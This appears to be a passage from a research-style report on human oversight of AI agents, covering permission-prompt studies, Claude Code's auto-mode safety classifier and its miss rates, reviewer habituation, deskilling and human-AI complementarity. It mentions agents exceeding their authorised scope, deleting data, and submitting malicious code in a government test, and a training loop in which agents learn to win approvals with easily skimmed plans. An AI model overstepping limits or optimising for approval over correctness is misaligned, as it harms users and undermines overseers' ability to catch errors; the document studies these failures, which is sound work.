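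Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that careful review removes the benefit of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

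People probably overstate how careful they are. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, only three of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them. More than three-quarters of the people in the larger survey said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers had done the same, they would probably have caught more than one dangerous command in seven. The test setting may explain why they didn't, since 82% of survey respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

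Attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who regularly reviewed code that AI agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. In the earliest tenth of their 11,429 reviews, counted from when each person started, the reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions. In the latest tenth, they approved 42.4% and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell meanwhile, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

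Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, in which people inspect less because earlier inspections found little. Their main evidence is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But better code would have the same effect, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on and more reason to approve. The agents' developers released updates during the period, and the study has no direct measure of code quality. *Habituation at the Gate* therefore shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that their judgement got worse.

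A company can look for the same change in its own records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, or whether review time fails to rise as the agent's operations become more complex. Neither sign proves inattention, but a reviewer who spends four seconds on both a one-line command and a 200-line script probably hasn't read the script.

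Even an attentive reviewer can approve something harmful if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

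### Plainer prompts and more frequent errors

People do much better when they can understand the requests and when a larger share of the requests are wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions over an imaginary day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or announcing in public that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

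The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Their detection rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, even though they spent only about eight seconds on each action. Plain language may explain some of the difference, but so may the high share of bad requests (more than a third of the total) and sessions too short for much fatigue. The experiment does not separate these causes.

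The participants' mistakes varied in seriousness. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, which few users would mind. But 12 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and 12 let the assistant read the user's private messages.

Another group of 44 participants saw only ten prompts, seven of which were overreach, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 prompts. This suggests that filtering out harmless requests doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. The filter might still help over a working day, since a session of about two minutes may be too short to become tedious.

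### How the automated check works

Auto mode, the Claude Code setting that uses the classifier, sends it only some actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tools that only read or search files run immediately, and so do commands covered by narrow rules the user has set. Auto mode ignores user rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can inspect and reverse them later. The remaining actions go to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

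The classifier works in two stages. A quick check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same material before deciding. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence the decision. Neither receives tool results, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. This means the classifier can lack information it needs. If an agent tries to cancel job 4172, for instance, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

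When the classifier blocks an action, it returns its reason to the agent, which usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running without a user interface. A person may then come back into the loop when an agent has repeatedly tried to do something dangerous, or when the classifier has been wrong several times. Anthropic's experiment did not test how well people judge such cases. They may pay more attention to a rare prompt, but they may also be eager to restart a stalled task.

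The classifier's full process raises fewer false alarms than its quick check alone, but it misses more actions that should be blocked. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff's work, the quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full process 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

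Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the classifier doesn't know

The classifier did far worse in an independent test where the risk came from what users left out of their instructions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as deleting old files, without always saying whose files they could delete. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the intended limits and blocked 19 of the 52 legitimate ones. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approved 78 of 84 actions that exceeded the limits.

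For 132 of the 143 such actions across the three products tested, neither the request nor the results of earlier commands ruled the action out. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only one person's files in one part of the system. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell to 8% and its rate of false blocks to 2%. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so these agents probably exceed their limits less often in everyday work. But the test shows that people still have an advantage over a classifier, because the user knows, or can find out, whose files the agent should delete. The user can use that knowledge to refuse a bad command or to state the limit beforehand.

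Some commands have harmful effects that neither the user nor the classifier can see. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a tool that deployed the project but also overwrote a source file. The other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. A person reading either command would have had no more reason to refuse it than the classifier did. In both cases, a trial run in an isolated copy revealed the damage.

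The database example gives a rough idea of how much these error rates matter. As before, 60% of the agent's proposals are good, a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 10, and asking the human loses nothing.

| Reviewer | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent acts alone) | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Testers in Anthropic's study | 86% | 0% (assumed) | 2.5 |
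| Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action | 40% | 6% | 4.0 |
| Anthropic's classifier, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 0.4% (from staff use) | 5.5 |
| The same classifier in the test by Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 54% | 37% | 1.6 |
| The same classifier in that test, limits stated | 8% | 2% | 5.6 |
| A perfect judge | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank people against the classifier in general, but they show how much the results depend on the task. When the limits are unstated, using the classifier would be worse than having no reviewer, because it would block so many good actions. In practice the loss would be smaller, since a blocked agent can often try another approach.

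### Harm in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode outside the laboratory. It used May and June 2026 sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

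But these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and ten in each mode did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

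Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a live database, where more can go wrong than in a test project, may prefer to approve each command. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic examined, but differences in the users or their work could also explain that. The field data are therefore consistent with the experiment but add little independent support. A stronger test would assign the mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions.

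### Watching a machine that usually works

A person on the loop has a harder task than someone answering prompts, because nothing requires them to respond until something goes wrong. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of them after about half an hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people reviewing code with AI, places it alongside the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. The researchers expected reviewers' written comments to deteriorate similarly, but found a change only in their behaviour, with approval rates following a steady trend.

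A fatal accident in 2018 shows how badly passive monitoring can fail. On the evening of 18 March, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

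The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the report, as quoted in Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 miles (63 km) per hour. At that speed, the car was about 35 centimetres from the woman when the operator began to steer.

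The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, and had looked at her phone throughout the trip, so a long shift does not explain the lapse. The vigilance decrement is a gradual loss of attention in people who start out attentive. Automation complacency can set in sooner, because people stop checking a machine they expect to work.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators ineffectively and for lacking adequate ways to deal with their complacency. The car's software failed in the kind of situation Uber had put an operator in the car to handle, but the company had not made sure that she was watching. A single crash cannot show how often operators look away, but this one shows that a person can have a clear view, working controls and several seconds' warning from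 events on the road, and still contribute nothing.

Software developers seem to have decided to do little monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, and reviewing the result.

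### Plans and tests as stand-ins

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is usually written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, while a permission request may concern one obscure command out of hundreds.

The 39% shows that the same people who approve almost every command are still willing to disagree with the agent when they can answer the question. It is not a detection rate, because nobody placed dangerous steps in these plans to see how many users would find them. A user may also reject a sensible plan because they prefer a different design or have just thought of something to add.

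Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also relied on plans when reviewing finished work. They judged the plan instead of the code, assuming that the agent had followed the plan. This saves a lot of reading, but a plan cannot include what the agent improvises later. For instance, someone who approved a sound plan for the agent's routine task at PocketOS would have had no warning of the deletion.

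Developers also used tests as a substitute for reviewing the agent's code. They took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. This moves human judgement from the code to the tests, where it may well be more useful, since one careful test can check every later version. But a test covers only what its author thought of. For example, tests that check whether an agent has split customers' names correctly would pass even if it had also deleted an unrelated column.

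The interviews also contain examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Developers deferred to agents most readily on subjects they did not know. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Reading every line does little to catch mistakes that the reader cannot recognise. Another participant gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

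Developers also said that code they had not written took longer to understand. Agents produce a lot of it, and each correction can change parts the developer has already checked. Some responded by reading every line of code that would become part of a larger system, but hardly any lines of a prototype. That seems a reasonable way to divide limited attention, as long as the prototype does not later become the product.

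The study's sample was small and unusual. Of the 17 participants, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most were experts with generous access to AI tools. They were interviewed in July and August 2025, when they mostly gave agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards. Anthropic now recommends auto mode for agents that work for hours, and their output is much harder to review in full. The shortcuts described in the interviews have probably become more common since then, though the study can't show this.

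### A change that a person refused

In July 2026, a human maintainer of a public open-source project refused to approve malicious code that an AI agent had submitted, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was testing the agent's abilities at the time, and says it found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

This reviewer was in a better position than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Maintainers know their own project, are responsible for what goes into it, and expect some strangers' contributions to be bad. They also review a complete change rather than one of dozens of commands in the middle of another task. These advantages may explain the success, but a single refusal does not show how many maintainers would have done the same. AISI judged that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on "human vigilance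 rather than a technical barrier".

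## How working with AI changes the overseer

Maintainers can recognise bad code partly because they have written and repaired so much of the project themselves. If AI agents take over that work, the people who oversee them get less of the practice that oversight relies on. A feedback loop that includes a person changes what that person practises and, in some experiments, how they judge what they see.

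### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how automation changes the operator's job in factories and power stations. A designer who regards the operators as unreliable automates as much of their job as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, typically monitoring the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. They no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice.

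Skilled operators bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, whereas beginners make it swing around the target. Lack of practice especially weakens people's fine judgment of how much to correct and when, so a former expert who takes over may set the process swinging like a beginner. The operator then has trouble telling whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

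Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

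The machine hands over control when conditions are abnormal, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator takes over late, when the fault is difficult to handle. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

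The damage may take years to appear. The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Her paper reviews other people's research and does not measure how much skill operators lost, so it explains why deskilling should happen but doesn't show how large or common the effect is.

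### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected and the displayed speed fell from about 275 knots to 60. According to the final report of France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the co-pilot at the controls moved his sidestick rapidly from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time the reading was correct again, the aircraft was climbing and had lost about 50 knots.

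Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous warning began to sound, meaning that the wings were about to stall and lose lift. The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned from his rest break less than a minute later, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet (3,000 metres) a minute. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

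The large control movements resemble those of Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, and the co-pilot had probably done little flying by hand. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, and on long flights the autopilot does most of the flying in between. Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the latest training season, but the BEA's interim report found that they had no training for the situation they faced, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011). Three of the BEA report's ten new recommendations concerned training, including manual handling. The crash is therefore better evidence that pilots had never acquired a skill than that they had lost it.

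Skill was only part of the problem. The pilots never mentioned the stall warning, and the cockpit did not directly display the angle of the wings to the airflow, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The warning also gave misleading feedback. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, even though the aircraft was still stalled. It sounded again after the co-pilot briefly pushed the nose down, which was the right correction, so a pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that he had made things worse.

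### Doctors with the AI switched off

Few studies have measured deskilling from AI. The most discussed measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without the tool once they were used to it.

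The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided procedures in the three months before with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

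Besides deskilling or chance, the fall in detection rates may reflect a change in the patients or the pace of work. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, as they would have if those high rates had partly been luck. The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind of most concern) found per patient barely changed.

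If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors still did 648 procedures without AI in the second period, down by less than a fifth from the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who come to rely on a tool become less motivated and focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. That would be a change of habit, which people might reverse more quickly than a loss of skill.

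Two later studies found no such decline. One, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the analysis covered 4,712 matched procedures. In rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved with experience over the three years, which could hide some harm from AI.

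In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, compared the same 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they had stopped. The trial covered 5,013 procedures and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
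|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool, and this was the only statistically significant change. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be the easiest to miss.

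Neither study repeats the Polish one exactly. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may be real but temporary. Mori, who worked on both studies, had joined his Polish co-authors in calling for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. Until such trials exist, the Polish result is a reason to measure unaided performance wherever AI is introduced, but it is too weak to show that AI generally makes experts worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

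### Learning a machine's bias

Overseers may also keep their skills but come to share the machine's errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Fifty people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.

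The network enlarged the bias because the answers were noisy. When individual answers are unreliable, a network can improve its predictions by favouring whichever answer is more common. The researchers confirmed this with artificial data. A network trained on correct answers with a 3-point bias reproduced that bias, while one trained on random answers with the same bias chose "more sad" every time.

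A new group of people then worked with the network trained on human answers. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last block of trials, they chose it 61.4% of the time in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's. They had learned to see the faces more as the network classified them, rather than just copying its answers.

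People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift, partly because human answers were less biased and partly because of the label. Human answers that the researchers falsely labelled as AI did produce some drift. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own first estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised people's estimates by about two points. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong relative to their baselines.

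The sessions were short and used ambiguous pictures, and an expert with years of experience may be harder to sway. The experiment with faces also went around the loop only once, because the researchers did not train another network on the second group's answers. Still, the results point to a risk that working with a machine makes its errors look right to the overseer, who is most useful for catching those errors. A test of overall accuracy could miss this risk.

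### From poor approvals to training data

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) combines these concerns in one claim about AI agents: "Oversight degrades the overseer." The paper argues that the more an agent does, the less its user practises the work and follows what is happening, and that the user needs to do both to judge the agent's actions.

This position paper presents no new experiment. It cites other people's research showing that users accept wrong outputs, take shortcuts in checking them and sometimes do worse at tasks they have handed to a machine. For example, it cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

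Most of this research is about people who use AI to do a task, so applying it to people who oversee AI is an inference. Someone who reviews an agent's code all day writes less code but reads more of it, and might get better at spotting faults. Yu and colleagues found that code reviewers' scrutiny fell, but this could be because the reviewers became less able to oversee agents or because the agents' code improved. It is therefore still unclear whether overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

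Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop through training. A tired user approves a plan without examining it. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version to win more approvals. Confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim win approval easily, so the new version produces more of them, and its users examine even less. In Wiener's terms, the developer's sensor has drifted, and the loop now corrects the agent towards the wrong reference. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want correct actions.

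Parts of this loop are well documented. Developers train language models on human preferences, and users prefer agreeable answers. The experiments with faces add some support by showing how training can turn a slight tendency in unreliable answers into a strong one. Human approvals can be unreliable. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and a developer who used those approvals as training data would have labelled every approved command as good.

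But Mitchell and colleagues do not show that any developer trains on permission prompts in this way, or that an agent has become harder to oversee as a result. Developers can also break the loop by checking a sample of approvals against what the actions did. The paper recommends auditing approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before training on them.

### Friction, rotation and practice

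Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, most of them from research on other kinds of automation. They do not test these remedies on people who oversee agents.

Deliberate friction makes the user think before approving. A reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Recording the decision first should stop the recommendation from influencing that decision. But the participants who judged faces also answered first on every trial, and they still absorbed the network's bias over time. Friction also lengthens each review, which can be a problem when requests are already waiting. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when the design discourages over-reliance.

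Staff can rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Vigilance research gives good reason to relieve people who are watching for rare events, but it is less certain that rotation protects skill. Doctors at the Polish centres were in effect already rotating between days with and without AI, and unaided detection fell anyway. Doctors at the centre Okumura and colleagues studied also worked both ways and showed no decline. Neither study compared rotation with constant use of AI, so rotation may still have helped in both places.

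Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that was impractical. Operators may welcome this. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the staff otherwise switched the process to manual. A developer could similarly fix some faults each week without an agent.

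Practice has to resemble the emergency, though, and trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. After flight 447, the BEA likewise called for training that prepares crews for unexpected events (Werfelman, 2012, *Expect the Unexpected*). These recommendations are sensible given how people learn, but they are not evidence that the training works.

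A company can also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. This has an advantage over teaching reviewers to notice their own lapses, because people may not know how much a machine has influenced them. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors in what reviewers see doesn't make the agent itself less reliable, but reviewers who know about the practice may mistake a real danger for another test.

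### Whether a lost skill matters

A natural reply is that people lose skills whenever a tool makes them unnecessary, and are often better off. If the AI is always available and does the job better, it hardly matters how well a doctor would do without it.

The reply can be checked with numbers. Suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, the average in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, and that becoming used to it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. If a is the share of procedures with AI, the average change is

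8.1a − 6(1 − a)

This is positive if AI is on for more than about 43% of procedures. A hospital that almost always has the tool would have a large net benefit, even if deskilling were as bad as the Polish estimate.

However, the first number may be too high. The trials compared procedures with AI to unaided ones, and if the doctors had already grown used to AI, their unaided results may have been worse than before. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% may be due to chance, but these figures show no benefit to patients from introducing AI.

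The reply is also weaker for oversight than for ordinary work. A driver who can no longer read a paper map loses little as long as navigation software works, but someone whose job is to notice when the software is wrong still needs to know the roads. The skill becomes unnecessary only if something else catches the errors or they do little harm. Bainbridge accepted that some emergencies leave no useful role for human skill. If a process can fail within seconds, she argued, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

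AI might help train people who still need the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had used AI in their initial training did better in later colonoscopies. The study followed only six doctors, but its result fits the finding that people's own judgement improves when they work with an accurate machine. It is less clear how trainees would learn to recognise errors that the machine rarely makes, or errors that they have only ever seen the machine make.

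## Whether a person and an AI together outperform the AI alone

A person who can recognise some of an AI's errors will also sometimes overrule it when it is right. Whether the two achieve complementarity, meaning that they do better together than either does alone, depends largely on whether the person corrects the AI more often than they wrongly overrule it. Many studies show only that people do better with an AI than without one. That is a much easier test, and passing it doesn't show that the person adds anything, since a poor chess player also improves by copying a good player's moves.

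### Corrections and spoiled answers

Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 patients and gets 90 right. A doctor sees each answer and can replace it. The doctor corrects five of the ten errors but also replaces eight good answers with bad ones. Together they get

90 + 5 − 8 = 87

right, which is three fewer than the AI alone. If the doctor corrects the same five errors and spoils only three good answers, they get 92.

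More generally, let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its good answers that the person spoils. The accuracy of the pair is

p + c(1 − p) − sp

This is higher than p only if c(1 − p) is greater than sp, or

c/s > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9 to 1, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The doctor who spoils three answers meets this threshold, at 15 times as likely, but the doctor who spoils eight is only 5.6 times as likely.

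| Accuracy of the AI | Errors per 100 cases | c must exceed s by a factor of | Good answers that a person who corrects half the errors can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 5 | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, the person has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. The table also assumes that the person keeps finding half of the errors. This is optimistic because the remaining errors are probably harder to see, and Anthropic's experiment with testers also provides weak evidence that they are.

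A person can improve on an AI's results without being more accurate than the AI overall. Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether growths are cancerous, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, both would be right in 72, only the AI in 18, only the doctor in eight, and neither in two. If the doctor always overruled the AI when they disagreed, the final decision would be right in 80 cases, and if the doctor always deferred, it would be right in 90. If the doctor could somehow tell which eight of the 26 disagreements the AI had got wrong, and overruled it only in those, the total would rise to 98.

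The pair's accuracy therefore depends on the doctor knowing when to overrule the AI. Suppose the doctor does so only when certain, and that this covers six of the eight cases where only the doctor is right and four of the 18 where only the AI is. Together they then get 92 cases right. The doctor has fewer chances to correct the AI if he or she has come to share its errors, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did when judging faces, because the two will then agree in cases where both are wrong.

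### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many experiments, on this subject. The researchers searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their criteria. Those papers described 106 experiments with 370 results. Each experiment had to report how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together, because nobody can tell whether the person helped the AI without knowing how the AI did alone.

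Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations. People and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined score would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores alone. The combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone. On average, then, people did better with the AI than without it, but the stronger partner would have done better alone.

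That average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. As an example, they cite a research team that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

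In every 100 answers about hotel reviews, people spoiled four more than they corrected. In every 100 about birds, they corrected 17 more than they spoiled, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, it is bad news for human overseers, because as AI improves, more tasks become like the hotel reviews and fewer like the birds.

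The type of task also made a difference. The combination scored 0.27 below the better partner on decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above it on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

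This suggests giving the person and the AI the parts of a decision that each does best. Only three of the experiments divided the work this way in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on. Explaining the AI's answers and showing how confident it was, two more popular remedies, made no measurable difference on average.

The meta-analysis is now mainly a historical benchmark. It covers AI systems that today's models have overtaken, and laboratory tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues say may not represent practical use. Results varied enormously between experiments. A small part of the measured loss may also be statistical, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured averages. The researchers found no sign of publication bias in the main comparison, but they did in the comparison with people alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.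 Their finding about relative strength is the most likely to hold for newer systems, since it agrees with the arithmetic of corrections and spoiled answers.

### Pooling separate opinions

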